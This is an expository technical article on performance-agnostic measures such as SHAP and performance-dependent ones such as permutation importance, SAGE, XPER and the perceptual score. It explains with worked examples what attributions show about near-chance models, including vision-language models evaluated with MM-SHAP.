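# Performance-agnostic and performance-dependent explanation measures: what an attribution can show about a model that is not accurate

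## What do the two kinds of explanation measure compute?

A predictive model is a function that takes a set of inputs and returns an output. In a medical model, the inputs might be a patient's age, weight and blood pressure, and the output a number (expected blood sugar), a class ("diabetic" or "not diabetic") or a probability for each class. A training procedure fits the function to past cases that come with correct answers, called labels. The fitted function is often too complicated to read. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, and a large neural network contains billions of fitted numbers, so inspecting them rarely reveals which inputs matter. Explanation measures are calculations meant to show this by giving each input a number, called an attribution, for its share in the model's output or in the model's success.

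Performance-agnostic measures compute how much a model's output changes when an input is changed or removed, while performance-dependent measures compute how much the input improves the model's predictions. The output of an inaccurate model may change a lot in response to an input that doesn't improve its predictions, which makes it hard to say what an explanation of that model has established.

A score is a number that measures a model's success by comparing its predictions with the correct answers. Accuracy is the share of cases the model gets right. Log loss penalises a model for giving the correct answer a low probability. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. R², a common score for numerical predictions, measures the improvement over always predicting the average. Researchers compute the score on held-out data, meaning cases not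 used in training, because a flexible model can memorise its training cases.

Each score has a chance level, which is the value expected from guessing. It is 0.5 for AUC and 0 for R². For accuracy, it depends on how common each class is. With two equally common classes it is 0.5, but if nine patients in ten are healthy, a model that always returns "healthy" reaches 0.9. A near-chance classifier is one whose held-out score is close to the chance level. The description needs to name the score, because a classifier can be near chance on one score and well above it on another. For example, a model might give every patient a probability of diabetes below one half, but give higher probabilities to the patients who have it. Its accuracy is no better than always answering "healthy", but its AUC is well above 0.5.

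### Permutation importance

*Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) introduced the oldest widely used measure of an input's contribution to a score. Each tree in a random forest trains on a random sample of the cases, and the cases left out of that sample, called "out of bag", serve as the tree's held-out data. Breiman shuffled the values of one input among the out-of-bag cases, ran the cases through the trees again, compared the resulting votes with the true classes, and reported the percentage rise in misclassification. Shuffling keeps the input's values and their frequencies the same but moves the values to different cases, which removes any link between the input and the correct answer.

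The procedure works for any model and any score. The documentation of scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, gives the formula in *Permutation feature importance*:

$$i_j = s - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_{k,j}$$

Here $i_j$ is the importance of input $j$, $s$ is the model's score on the intact data, $K$ is the number of shuffles per input, and $s_{k,j}$ is the score after the $k$-th shuffle of input $j$. The worked example in the documentation is a linear model of diabetes with a held-out R² of 0.356. Shuffling a blood measurement labelled s5 lowers R² by 0.204, body mass index by 0.176, blood pressure by 0.088 and sex by 0.056. These four drops add up to 0.524, which is more than the model's R². Permutation importance measures the drop in score from shuffling one input at a time, and the formula does not require these drops to sum to the score.

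The number also describes only one fitted model. In another set of diabetes data, Breiman found that variable 2 had by far the largest importance and variable 8 the next largest. A forest with variable 2 alone had an error rate of 29.7%, and adding variable 8 lowered it only to 29.4%, because the two variables carry some of the same information. Conversely, an input of low importance in a bad model could be very important in a good one, according to scikit-learn's documentation, which recommends checking the held-out score before computing importances.

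### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it answers a question about fair division: if a group of players earns a payout together, how much of it should each player receive? Applied to models, the players are the inputs. The calculation requires a payout function $v$, which gives a number $v(S)$ for every subset $S$ of the inputs, including the empty set and the full set. Casalicchio, Molnar and Bischl (2018), in *Visualizing the Feature Importance for Black Box Models*, picture the inputs entering a room one by one in random order. Each input receives the change in payout at the moment it enters, and its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

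$$\phi_j(v) = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v\big(B_j(\pi)\cup\{j\}\big) - v\big(B_j(\pi)\big)\Big]$$

The symbol $\phi_j(v)$ denotes the Shapley value of input $j$. The $d$ inputs can be added in $d!$ different orders. For each order $\pi$, the set $B_j(\pi)$ contains the inputs added before $j$.

Suppose there are two inputs, A and B, and the payout is 0 with neither, 4 with A alone, 2 with B alone and 10 with both. If A enters first, A adds 4 and B adds 6. If B enters first, B adds 2 and A adds 8. The Shapley values are the averages, 6 for A and 4 for B, which add up to the full payout of 10. Ten inputs can enter in more than 3.6 million orders, so software usually estimates Shapley values from a random sample.

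The formula is appealing because it is the only rule of division that satisfies all five conditions listed in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020). Three of these are that the shares sum to the difference between the full payout and the empty one, that inputs that always contribute equally receive equal shares, and that an input that never changes the payout receives zero. None of the conditions specifies what the payout is, so it can be money, a probability or a log loss.

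### SHAP: dividing an output

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), Lundberg and Lee chose the model's output as the payout and called the resulting attributions SHAP values. Take a single case with input values $x$, and write $x_S$ for the values of the inputs in $S$. The payout of $S$ is the output one would expect from the model $f$ while knowing only those values:

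$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the data, and $X$ is the inputs of a randomly drawn case. When no inputs are known, the payout is the model's average output, which Lundberg and Lee call the base value. When all inputs are known, the payout is the model's output for the case, $f(x)$. The SHAP values of a case therefore add up to $f(x)$ minus the base value. If a model's average predicted probability of diabetes is 0.30 and its prediction for one patient is 0.75, that patient's SHAP values sum to 0.45.

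For a linear model with independent inputs, the formula simplifies to $\phi_j = w_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$, which is the input's weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average. A large weight on a widely varying input yields large SHAP values, whether or not that weight is sensible.

Analysts often summarise an input's importance across a dataset with mean absolute SHAP, the average size of that input's SHAP values. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) points out that this average does not require labels. Once the model is trained, deleting or randomising the labels in the held-out data would leave every SHAP value unchanged. SHAP values may still reflect the training labels, because those labels shaped the model, but the calculation does not measure whether the training succeeded.

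### Sorting the measures

Explanation measures can be divided by whether calculating them requires the correct answers. Casalicchio and colleagues made the same distinction, using "feature effects" for measures that don't require them and "feature importance" for measures that do, but noted that other researchers also use "importance" for methods based only on the model's predictions. Clearer names are "performance-agnostic", a term from research on models that combine images and text, and "performance-dependent". A performance-agnostic measure requires only the model and its inputs, while a performance-dependent measure also requires the correct answers because it is calculated from changes in a score.

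| Measure | Quantity it works from | Needs correct answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the output | Change in output per tiny change in an input | No |
| SHAP, mean absolute SHAP | The model's output, divided among inputs | No |
| Flip rate | Share of predictions that change when an input changes | No |
| Permutation importance | Fall in a score after shuffling | Yes |
| Drop-column importance | Fall in a score after retraining without the input | Yes |
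| SAGE | Reduction in a loss, divided among inputs | Yes |

The flip rate is how often changing an input changes the classification. *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory* (2015) defines an input's influence this way, with the example of an online advertisement that appears more or less often when the user's gender changes. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) describes a graded version, which replaces an input's value with values from other cases and averages the change in the model's log odds for a class. Both measures alter the input almost as Breiman's permutation importance does, but they compare the new prediction with the old one instead of comparing both with the truth.

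Drop-column importance, also known as leave-one-covariate-out, trains a second model without the input and reports how much its loss, a score on which lower is better, exceeds the original model's. This slightly changes what is being measured, because the second model may learn to compensate for the missing input by using similar ones. For that reason, *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (2024) uses retraining to study the process that generated the data rather than one particular predictor.

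SAGE, the measure that Covert and colleagues introduced, is the most instructive entry because it is so nearly SHAP. It removes inputs in the same way, by averaging the output over their possible values given the inputs that remain. Write $f_S(X_S)$ for that averaged output, $f_\varnothing$ for the average output with no inputs known, $Y$ for the correct answer and $\ell$ for a loss. The payout is

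$$v_f(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\big]$$

or in words, how much the inputs in $S$ reduce the model's loss. SAGE values are the Shapley values of this payout. They also equal the average, over all cases, of SHAP values for the loss in place of the output.

So the kind of measure depends on the quantity being divided, not on the Shapley formula. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 existing methods by three choices: how the method removes inputs, what model behaviour it explains, and how it summarises each input's effect. These choices are independent, so an analyst can apply the Shapley formula to either an output or a loss.

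Whether an explanation measure depends on performance matters for weak models. SAGE values add up to the model's total reduction in loss compared with its own average output. If the reduction is zero, any positive values are cancelled by negative ones. SHAP values add up to the difference between the output and the base value, which can be large even when the output has moved away from the correct answer.

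A measure can use a loss function without being performance-dependent. Shapley Effects, for example, uses a loss to compare the model's output from some of the inputs with its output from all of them, so Covert and colleagues class it as a measure of influence on the output. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) evaluates "model reliance" with a loss on the correct answers, which makes it performance-dependent, although its name suggests that it concerns the model alone.

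### Three claims about an input

People usually report an attribution to support one of three conclusions, which differ in strength. The weakest is that the model depends on the input, so that changing the input changes the output. Performance-agnostic measures address this claim, but SHAP can also credit an input the model ignores. Suppose a model uses height and ignores weight. Tall people tend to be heavier, so knowing someone's weight changes the expected output, and the SHAP formula above gives weight some credit. SAGE can also credit unused inputs. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) treats this as a defect in SAGE, while Covert and colleagues think it may sometimes be desirable. The default in the SHAP software avoids it by drawing the missing values without regard to the known ones. An ignored input then receives exactly zero, but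 the software evaluates the model on improbable combinations, such as a very tall person with a child's weight.

Performance-dependent measures address the stronger claim that an input improves a particular score for a given model and dataset. If shuffling an input changes the score, it must have changed some predictions, so a non-zero permutation importance also shows that the model depends on the input. The converse does not hold, because predictions can change without changing the score. A low value also does not prove that an input is useless, since when two inputs contain overlapping information, the model may still get that information from one while the other is shuffled.

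An experiment on cooperation illustrates the difference between the two claims. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) had groups of players decide how much to contribute to a shared fund, under 360 combinations of rules. They trained a model to predict how well groups do when players can punish one another. On new games its R² was 0.53, against 0.02 for the averaged forecasts of 53 academics. Shuffling the data on whether players could communicate raised the prediction error by 60%. The return on each coin contributed had little bearing on accuracy, even though its SHAP values pointed in a consistent direction. This is a mild case, because the model predicted well and the input had only a small effect on its output.

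The strongest claim is that the model has learned structure, meaning that it has picked up some regularity in its training data. No measure in the table computes this. A held-out improvement is good evidence for it, because a pattern from the training cases has helped on cases not used in training. Dependence is much weaker evidence, because a network's output varies with its inputs even before training, when its weights are random, and a model that has memorised accidents of its training cases also depends on its inputs. But a poor score does not show that training achieved nothing, because a score registers only what makes the final answer more correct. Can heavy dependence on an input still be evidence of learning if the input does not improve the score?

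## When do the two kinds of measure disagree?

A model can depend on an input that does not improve its score, as an example small enough to work out by hand shows. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent fair coins, each 0 or 1, and let the model predict $x_1$ and ignore $x_2$. Consider three worlds that share this model and these coins and differ only in the labels. In the matching world, the label equals $x_1$. In the unrelated world, the label is another independent fair coin. In the reversed world, the label is the opposite of $x_1$, so the model is always wrong.

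The model's accuracy is 1 in the matching world, 0.5 in the unrelated world and 0 in the reversed world. Shuffling $x_1$ across cases makes the model's predictions unrelated to the outcomes, so its accuracy becomes 0.5 in every world. The permutation importances of $x_1$ are therefore +0.5, 0 and -0.5. SHAP compares each output with the model's average output, which is 0.5. The output is 1 when $x_1$ is 1 and 0 when $x_1$ is 0, so the SHAP value of $x_1$ is +0.5 or -0.5 in each case, and its average absolute value is 0.5 in all three worlds.

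| | Matching world | Unrelated world | Reversed world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Permutation importance of $x_1$ | +0.5 | 0 | -0.5 |
| Permutation importance of $x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute SHAP of $x_1$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean absolute SHAP of $x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Permutation importance distinguishes the three worlds, and mean absolute SHAP does not. In the unrelated world, however, permutation importance is 0 both for $x_1$, which decides every prediction, and for $x_2$, which the model ignores. Someone who had only those importances could not tell which coin the model uses, or whether it uses either.

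On a real test set, the permutation importance of $x_1$ would also be only approximately 0. With 100 cases, the accuracy of a coin-flipping model has a standard deviation of 0.05, so the importance would often be around 0.05 above or below zero, even after averaging over many shuffles. Mean absolute SHAP would stay very close to 0.5. It varies less here only because it doesn't use the labels, and a larger test set would not move it towards zero.

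Performance-dependent measures can also disagree about the unrelated world. Suppose the score is squared error, the average squared difference between output and label. The model is wrong in half the cases, so its squared error is 0.5. Shuffling $x_1$ leaves the error at 0.5, so permutation importance is again 0. SAGE removes $x_1$ by averaging the output over its possible values. The model then outputs 0.5 in every case, which lowers the squared error to 0.25 and gives $x_1$ a SAGE value of -0.25. The results differ because shuffling replaces one confident prediction with another, whereas averaging replaces it with an uncertain one. For a model at chance, a permutation importance of 0 and a negative SAGE value may therefore reflect the same behaviour.

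### Why no label-free measure can tell the worlds apart

A performance-agnostic measure is a function $A(f, P_X)$ of the model $f$ and the input distribution $P_X$. The three worlds have the same $f$ and $P_X$ and differ only in how the label depends on the inputs, which is not an argument of $A$. The measure must therefore have the same value in all three.

The same argument applies beyond SHAP and coins. For example, the flip rate is 0.5 in all three worlds if each case gets a random new value of $x_1$. Combining a dozen such measures does not help, because the combination still depends only on $f$ and $P_X$. The relabelling works for any two-class model, however large, because one can always imagine three sets of labels: one that agrees with every prediction, one that comes from coin flips, and one that contradicts every prediction. A label-free measure therefore has the same value for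 a given model whether that model is accurate, at chance or always wrong.

Such a measure can therefore show that a model's output depends on a feature, but not that the output is correct. The model's output varies with $x_1$ in all three worlds, so an attribution of 0.5 supports that conclusion in each. But $x_1$ helps the model predict the label only in the matching world, so the same attribution can't establish that it helps.

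The argument is limited because it holds the model fixed, whereas in practice the training labels shape the model. A model trained successfully in the reversed world would predict the opposite of $x_1$. Its mean absolute SHAP would again be 0.5, but every individual SHAP value would change sign. An analyst who already knew that $x_1 = 1$ goes with a label of 0 could tell from the signs that the original model has the relationship backwards. This check is legitimate, but it is no longer label-free because it relies on the analyst's knowledge of the correct labels.

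### Effects that cancel

An input can have a permutation importance of 0 over a whole dataset and still be related to the model's success in parts of it. Suppose the label equals $x_1$ in a random half of the cases and the opposite of $x_1$ in the rest. The model is right throughout one half and wrong throughout the other, so its accuracy is 0.5. Shuffling $x_1$ lowers accuracy from 1 to 0.5 in the half where the model is right and raises it from 0 to 0.5 in the half where it is wrong. The permutation importances in the two halves are therefore +0.5 and -0.5, which average to 0 over the whole dataset.

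Without a marker for the two halves, this world is indistinguishable from the unrelated one, because half of the cases with $x_1 = 1$ have the label 1 and half have the label 0. Seeing the structure requires another variable that shows which half a case belongs to. That variable might be $x_2$, with the label equal to $x_1$ when $x_2$ is 0 and opposite to it when $x_2$ is 1. A model that used both variables could then reach an accuracy of 1. The existing model has only the $x_1$ half of this rule, which does not improve accuracy on its own. Both kinds of measure give $x_2$ a value of 0 because they describe the model as it is, and this model does not use $x_2$.

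Casalicchio and colleagues built a simulation in which a variable's overall importance hides a similar dependence on a third variable. The outcome was $X_1 + X_2$ plus noise, with a further $10X_1$ added when a binary variable $X_3$ was 0 and $10X_2$ when it was 1. They trained a random forest on 10,000 cases and measured each variable's importance by how much shuffling it raised the forest's squared error. Over all cases, $X_1$ and $X_2$ were almost equally important, with $X_2$ at about 77. Where $X_3$ was 0, the importance of $X_1$ was 152.5 and that of $X_2$ was 1.4. Where $X_3$ was 1, the figures were 1.3 and 151.5. The overall figure describes neither group, even though all the values are positive and so none cancel out.

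Their method for finding such groups starts from local importance, the expected change in loss for a single case when the analyst replaces its value of an input with values from other cases. The average of the local importances is the ordinary permutation importance. In a random forest for Boston house prices, the most important input was a measure of the social status of an area's residents. Yet its local importance was negative in 18 of the 166 test areas, meaning that the model's predictions for those areas would on average have been better with values from other areas. Leaving out the 18 areas raised the input's overall importance from 32.0 to 35.3.

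That rise means little, because dropping the cases where an input hurts tends to make the input look more helpful. The coins are an extreme example. In the unrelated world, the label is pure chance, yet an analyst who sorts the cases by whether the model was right can get a permutation importance of +0.5 in one group and -0.5 in the other. To show real cancellation, the analyst has to define the groups without using the labels, as Casalicchio and colleagues did with $X_3$, or confirm the pattern on new cases.

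### Scores that miss a change in the output

The two kinds of measure can also disagree because the score is too coarse. In the matching world, where the label equals $x_1$, a model that outputs the probability $0.6 + 0.3x_1$ for class 1 gives 0.9 to every case whose label is 1 and 0.6 to every case whose label is 0. Both are above the usual threshold of one half, so the model always predicts class 1. It is right in half the cases, and shuffling $x_1$ changes none of its class predictions.

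| Score | Intact model | After shuffling $x_1$ | Uninformed guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (higher is better) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AUC (higher is better) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Log loss (lower is better) | 0.511 | 0.959 | 0.693 |

The model's accuracy is at chance, and the permutation importance of $x_1$ measured by accuracy is 0. Its AUC is perfect because every positive case has a higher probability than every negative case, and the permutation importance measured by AUC is 0.5. On log loss, the model is better than chance but not perfect. Its average loss is 0.105 on the positive cases and 0.916 on the negative ones, where it gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.4. The overall mean is 0.511, compared with 0.693 for predicting 0.5 every time. After $x_1$ is shuffled, the model sometimes gives a negative case a probability of 0.9, and its log loss rises to 0.959.

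Mean absolute SHAP for $x_1$ is 0.15, since the output is always 0.15 above or below its average of 0.75. The attribution is small but real, and a performance-dependent measure confirms it if the analyst chooses a score that is sensitive to changes in probability. Label-free measures can also miss the effect if they are computed from a coarse output. The flip rate of the predicted class is 0 here, because the class never changes even though the probability does.

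The information is lost when an analyst applies a threshold, the probability above which a prediction counts as positive. *Shapley value-based approaches to explain the robustness of classifiers in machine learning* (Pelegrina and Siraj, 2022) gives the example of a fingerprint scanner that assigns a print a 0.40 probability of being valid. The system rejects the print at a threshold of 0.50 and accepts it at 0.30. Accuracy therefore depends on the threshold, whereas AUC summarises performance over all thresholds. Raising the coin model's threshold from 0.50 to 0.75 would increase its accuracy from 0.5 to 1 without retraining.

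A model can also have good accuracy and bad log loss. Suppose it picks the right class in 80% of cases but always gives its choice a probability of 0.999. Its log loss is about 1.38, twice that of a model that always answers 0.5, because log loss penalizes confident errors very heavily. An analyst should check whether the input improves AUC or log loss before concluding from low accuracy that an attribution is uninformative.

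AUC depends only on the order of the outputs, so it is unaffected by how far apart they are. A model that output $0.1 + 0.8x_1$ would have the same AUC of 1 and the same permutation importance of 0.5, but a mean absolute SHAP of 0.4 instead of 0.15. Even when two models both rank every case correctly, the size of an input's SHAP values doesn't show how much that input adds to AUC.

### XPER: dividing a performance score

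Part of the disagreement between SHAP and permutation importance comes from how they combine inputs rather than from the labels. SHAP averages over every order in which inputs can enter, whereas permutation importance removes one input from the full set. Applying the Shapley formula to both the model's output and its performance score gives a cleaner comparison. Hué, Hurlin and colleagues (2022) developed a method for this, XPER ("explainable performance"), in *Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance*. They had credit scoring in mind, where banking supervisors and banks' own model validators need to know which inputs drive a model's performance.

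Write $G(y; x)$ for what one case contributes to the score. For accuracy, $G$ is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. (AUC compares pairs of cases, so $G$ then also depends on the outputs for other cases.) The payout of a set of inputs $S$ is

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[G(Y;\, X_S, X'_{\bar S})\big]$$

The label $Y$ and the inputs in $S$ come from the same case, while the values of all the other inputs, $X'_{\bar S}$, come from a different case drawn at random. The XPER value of an input is its Shapley value for this payout. XPER values add up to the model's score minus a benchmark, $v(\varnothing)$, which is the model's score when its inputs are unrelated to the label. For AUC the benchmark is 0.5.

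For accuracy, Hué and colleagues show that the XPER values add up to twice the covariance between label and prediction. In the coin example, this covariance is +0.25, 0 and -0.25 in the matching, unrelated and reversed worlds, so the XPER values of $x_1$ are +0.5, 0 and -0.5, the same as its permutation importances. The two measures differ when inputs interact. If the label and the prediction are both 1 when the two coins differ and both 0 otherwise, shuffling either coin lowers accuracy from 1 to 0.5. Each coin then has a permutation importance of 0.5, and these add up to 1 although the model's accuracy is only 0.5 above chance. XPER divides that 0.5 equally, giving each coin 0.25. Casalicchio and colleagues had found the same effect with an earlier Shapley split of performance, in a simulation where $X_1$, $X_2$, $X_3$ and the product of $X_1$ and $X_2$ all had equal effects. Permutation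 importance made $X_1$ and $X_2$ about twice as important as $X_3$, because it counted the product in full for both. The Shapley split made them about 1.5 times as important.

Hué and colleagues applied XPER to a model that predicts default on car loans, using data on 7,440 borrowers with ten inputs each. The model's AUC on test data was 0.7521, which is 0.2521 above chance, and a few inputs accounted for a large part of that difference. The inputs that contributed most to the AUC were not always the ones that contributed most to individual forecasts according to SHAP. The two kinds of measure can therefore rank inputs differently even when a model performs well above chance.

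The reason is easiest to see for accuracy. Hué and colleagues treat SHAP as a special case of XPER: put the model's output in place of $G$, and the label drops out. When the output $f(x)$ is a class, 0 or 1, the contribution of one case to accuracy is

$$G(y; x) = (1-y) + (2y-1)\,f(x)$$

Adding an input cannot change $1-y$, because the label of the case is fixed. It can change only $f(x)$, which the formula multiplies by +1 if the label is 1 and by -1 if the label is 0. It follows that for each case

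$$\phi_j^{\text{accuracy}} = (2y-1)\,\phi_j^{\text{SHAP}}$$

provided that both calculations draw the missing inputs from other cases in the same way. An input's contribution to accuracy is its SHAP value with the sign reversed for the negative cases. The input gets credit for pushing the output towards the correct answer and loses credit for pushing it away.

This identity explains every value for $x_1$ in the coin table. The SHAP values are +0.5 or -0.5 in every world. In the matching world every push is towards the label, so the contributions to accuracy are all +0.5. In the reversed world they are all -0.5, and in the unrelated world half are positive and half negative. Mean absolute SHAP discards the signs before averaging, so it is an upper limit on the size of the input's average contribution to accuracy. It equals the accuracy the input would add if every push were towards the label,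 and how much of that the input actually adds depends on the labels.

Rankings can change for the same reason. Suppose one input always moves a model's output by 0.3 but in the right direction only 60% of the time, while another always moves it by 0.1 and in the right direction 90% of the time. Mean absolute SHAP ranks the first input higher, at 0.3 against 0.1. Their contributions to accuracy are 0.3 × (0.6 - 0.4) = 0.06 for the first and 0.1 × (0.9 - 0.1) = 0.08 for the second, so the order reverses.

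The signs of SHAP and XPER values also mean different things. A negative SHAP value means that an input lowers the predicted probability of default for a particular borrower. The input's XPER value for that case is positive if the borrower repaid the loan, because the lower prediction helped, and negative if the borrower defaulted. A negative XPER value for the whole dataset means that, on average over the orders in which inputs are added, the model scores worse with the input's true values than with values drawn from other cases.

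The car loans also contain a real example of cancellation. Car price contributed about +20% to performance in one group of borrowers and about -20% in another. A single figure for all borrowers would make car price look much less influential than it is, and would hide that using it makes the model's predictions less accurate for some borrowers.

A negative contribution is a good reason to drop an input if the measure retrains the model, but not necessarily if it keeps the fitted model. Pelegrina and Siraj recommend dropping such inputs for their own measure, ShapAUC, which divides the part of the AUC above 0.5 among the inputs and retrains the model on every subset of them. If a model does worse with an input even after retraining, the input probably adds noise. XPER keeps the fitted model, so a negative value can also occur because the model uses an informative input in the wrong way. In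 the reversed world, the XPER value of $x_1$ is -0.5, the lowest it can be, even though $x_1$ completely determines the label. Dropping $x_1$ and guessing would raise the accuracy from 0 to 0.5, while keeping it and reversing the model's answers would raise the accuracy to 1.

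## What can be seen in a vision-language model that fails its task?

A vision-language model takes an image and a text as input. In visual question answering, the text is a question about the image, and the model outputs an answer. In image-sentence alignment, the text is a caption, and the model outputs the probability that it describes the image. Image and text are modalities, or types of input, and an attribution for a whole modality is meant to show how much the model gets from it.

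Researchers began computing such attributions because of unimodal collapse, in which a model given several modalities bases its answers on only one. For example, a model can answer every question that begins "How many" with "two", the most frequent answer in its training data, and often be right without using the image. Collapse is especially easy on SocialIQ, a set of questions about social situations in videos. In *Perceptual Score*, Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021) trained a model on the candidate answers alone, and it judged 68.65% of them correctly, compared with 64.84% for a baseline that also had the video and the question. An off-the-shelf sentiment classifier reached 66.7% without training on SocialIQ, because the correct answers tend to sound positive.

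A model that has collapsed onto one modality can still be accurate, so its accuracy does not reveal the collapse. Gat and colleagues built a performance-dependent measure with this case in mind. An inaccurate model may also use both modalities and still get the answer wrong. MM-SHAP, a later performance-agnostic measure, was designed partly to deal with that case.

### The perceptual score

The perceptual score is permutation importance for a whole modality. To measure the importance of images, the analyst gives each test question an image from a randomly chosen test case and records how far accuracy falls:

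$$P(M) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Acc}(\text{all modalities}) - \mathrm{Acc}(M\ \text{shuffled})\big]$$

Here $M$ is the modality, $\mathrm{Acc}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $Z$ is a normalising constant. LXMERT, a vision-language model from 2019, answered 68.97% of questions correctly in a large visual question answering dataset. Its accuracy fell to 36.46% when the images were shuffled and to 27.41% when the questions were shuffled. These drops of 32.51 and 41.56 points are its scores for images and questions before normalisation.

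Gat and colleagues found that CSS, then the leading model on a version of the dataset in which the training and test answers have different frequencies, barely used the images to answer yes/no questions. Shuffling the images lowered its accuracy on these questions only from 83.11% to 82.52%. CSS trains on extra samples with parts of the image or question masked, and Gat and colleagues suspected that these helped mainly by changing the balance of "yes" and "no" answers in training. They trained an older model, LMH, on samples from CSS's training but left every image and question unaltered. LMH's overall accuracy rose from 52.23% to 57.54%, close to CSS's 57.89%. The perceptual score was informative here because CSS was accurate enough on yes/no questions that shuffling the images could have lowered its accuracy substantially.

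There are two versions of $Z$. Task normalisation divides by the gap between perfect accuracy and the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. Model normalisation divides by the model's own accuracy, and Gat and colleagues intended it to remove the advantage of accurate models, so that the score reflects only how much a model relies on a modality. It does not do this near chance. Suppose there are two equally common answers and three models that depend on the image so completely that shuffling the images always leaves them at an accuracy of 0.5:

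| Accuracy | Fall after shuffling images | Task-normalised score | Model-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 80% | 44% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 20% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Model normalisation narrows the gap between the first two models, but if shuffling does not lower a model's accuracy, the score is zero whatever constant is used. When there are many possible answers, model normalisation can also exaggerate a small fall in accuracy. If the most common answer is right 3% of the time and shuffling lowers a model's accuracy from 4% to 3%, the task-normalised score is about 1% and the model-normalised score is 25%. For a model that is never right, the model-normalised score is undefined.

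### The case against accuracy differences

Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, argued that measures of a modality's contribution should not use accuracy at all, because a model that answers wrongly with the image will probably also answer wrongly without it. The difference in accuracy is then zero even if the image caused the wrong answer. They added that accuracy differences also fail on captions that don't match their images, because a mismatched pair usually stays mismatched when the image changes.

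The first argument is too strong for tasks with two answers. Any change to a wrong answer then makes it right, which gives that case a negative score, and Gat and colleagues say explicitly that the perceptual score can be negative. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy, $r$ the share of its right answers that change after shuffling, and $w$ the share of its wrong answers that change. Before normalisation, the score is

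$$P = a\,r - (1-a)\,w$$

On a task with two possible answers, if accuracy is 0.5 and shuffling changes 40% of both the right and the wrong answers, the score is 0.2 - 0.2 = 0. The wrong predictions affect the score, but their contribution cancels that of the right ones. Averaging the absolute values of the individual scores would instead give the flip rate, 0.4. Parcalabescu and Frank's argument is stronger when there are many possible answers. A model that wrongly calls a red bus green may answer "blue" when it receives another image, and the score for that case is zero although the answer has changed.

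Gat and colleagues generated data with three modalities, in which the label depended on the product of a hidden number in the first and a hidden number in the second. A logistic regression cannot represent a product, and its accuracy on 1,000 test cases was near chance, at 48%. The perceptual scores were -0.9 points for the first modality, -2.04 for the second and exactly 0 for the third, which was held constant. The first two scores varied by only 0.18 and 0.3 points between repeated rounds of shuffling, so the model's predictions depended on those modalities. But the size of the scores does not show how strongly, and a change of two points in either direction could be due to which 1,000 cases were in the test set. A small neural network trained on the same data reached 100% accuracy, with scores of 49.85 and 50.1 for the two informative modalities.

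The second argument is correct for a single pair. A model that correctly rejects a caption about a cat for a photograph of a dog will also reject it for a photograph of a bridge, so its accuracy doesn't change even if it compared image and caption carefully both times. But the perceptual score would work over a test set with equal numbers of matching and mismatched pairs. Shuffling the images turns the matching pairs into mismatches, so a perfect model rejects nearly everything, its accuracy against the original labels falls from 1 to about 0.5, and its task-normalised score is about 100%. The problem with the single pair comes from swapping the whole image and looking only at the final class. The labels don't cause it, because the flip rate would be zero there too. Hiding small parts of the image and watching the probability, as MM-SHAP does, would be more sensitive.

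### How MM-SHAP works

The calculation starts with one image and one text. The text is already divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Parcalabescu and Frank divide the image into square patches. They use more patches for longer texts to keep the numbers of patches and tokens similar, and most samples have 16 patches. They hide a token by replacing it with the marker for a masked word, and they hide a patch by setting its pixels to zero (black).

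The tokens and patches are the players in a Shapley calculation, and the payout is the model's output, such as the probability of a match. With $p$ players, there are $2^p$ subsets to leave visible. For captions of ordinary length, $p$ is about 40, which gives about a trillion subsets. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore run the model on a random sample of $2p+1$ subsets, or about 81. They use these outputs to estimate a Shapley value $\phi_j$ for each token and patch.

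They then drop the signs, add up the values within each modality, and divide by the total:

$$\Phi_T = \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{text}} |\phi_j|, \qquad \Phi_I = \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{image}} |\phi_j|, \qquad \text{T-SHAP} = \frac{\Phi_T}{\Phi_T+\Phi_I}$$

T-SHAP is the text's share and V-SHAP is the image's share, and the two add up to 100%. Suppose two words have Shapley values of +0.30 and -0.10, and two patches have +0.15 and -0.05. Ignoring signs, the text total is 0.40 and the image total is 0.20, so T-SHAP is 67% and V-SHAP is 33%. For a dataset, each share is averaged over the samples.

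Parcalabescu and Frank drop the sign of each contribution because they want to know whether a token is active, whichever way it pushes the output. The final division also discards the total size of the contributions.

### Results for six models

Parcalabescu and Frank tested LXMERT, CLIP and four variants of ALBEF. CLIP, from OpenAI, processes images and texts separately and compares them only at the end. ALBEF, from Salesforce, also has layers that combine the two earlier. The four variants were fine-tuned from one pretrained model on different tasks: two on retrieving images, one on finding the object a phrase refers to, and one on visual question answering.

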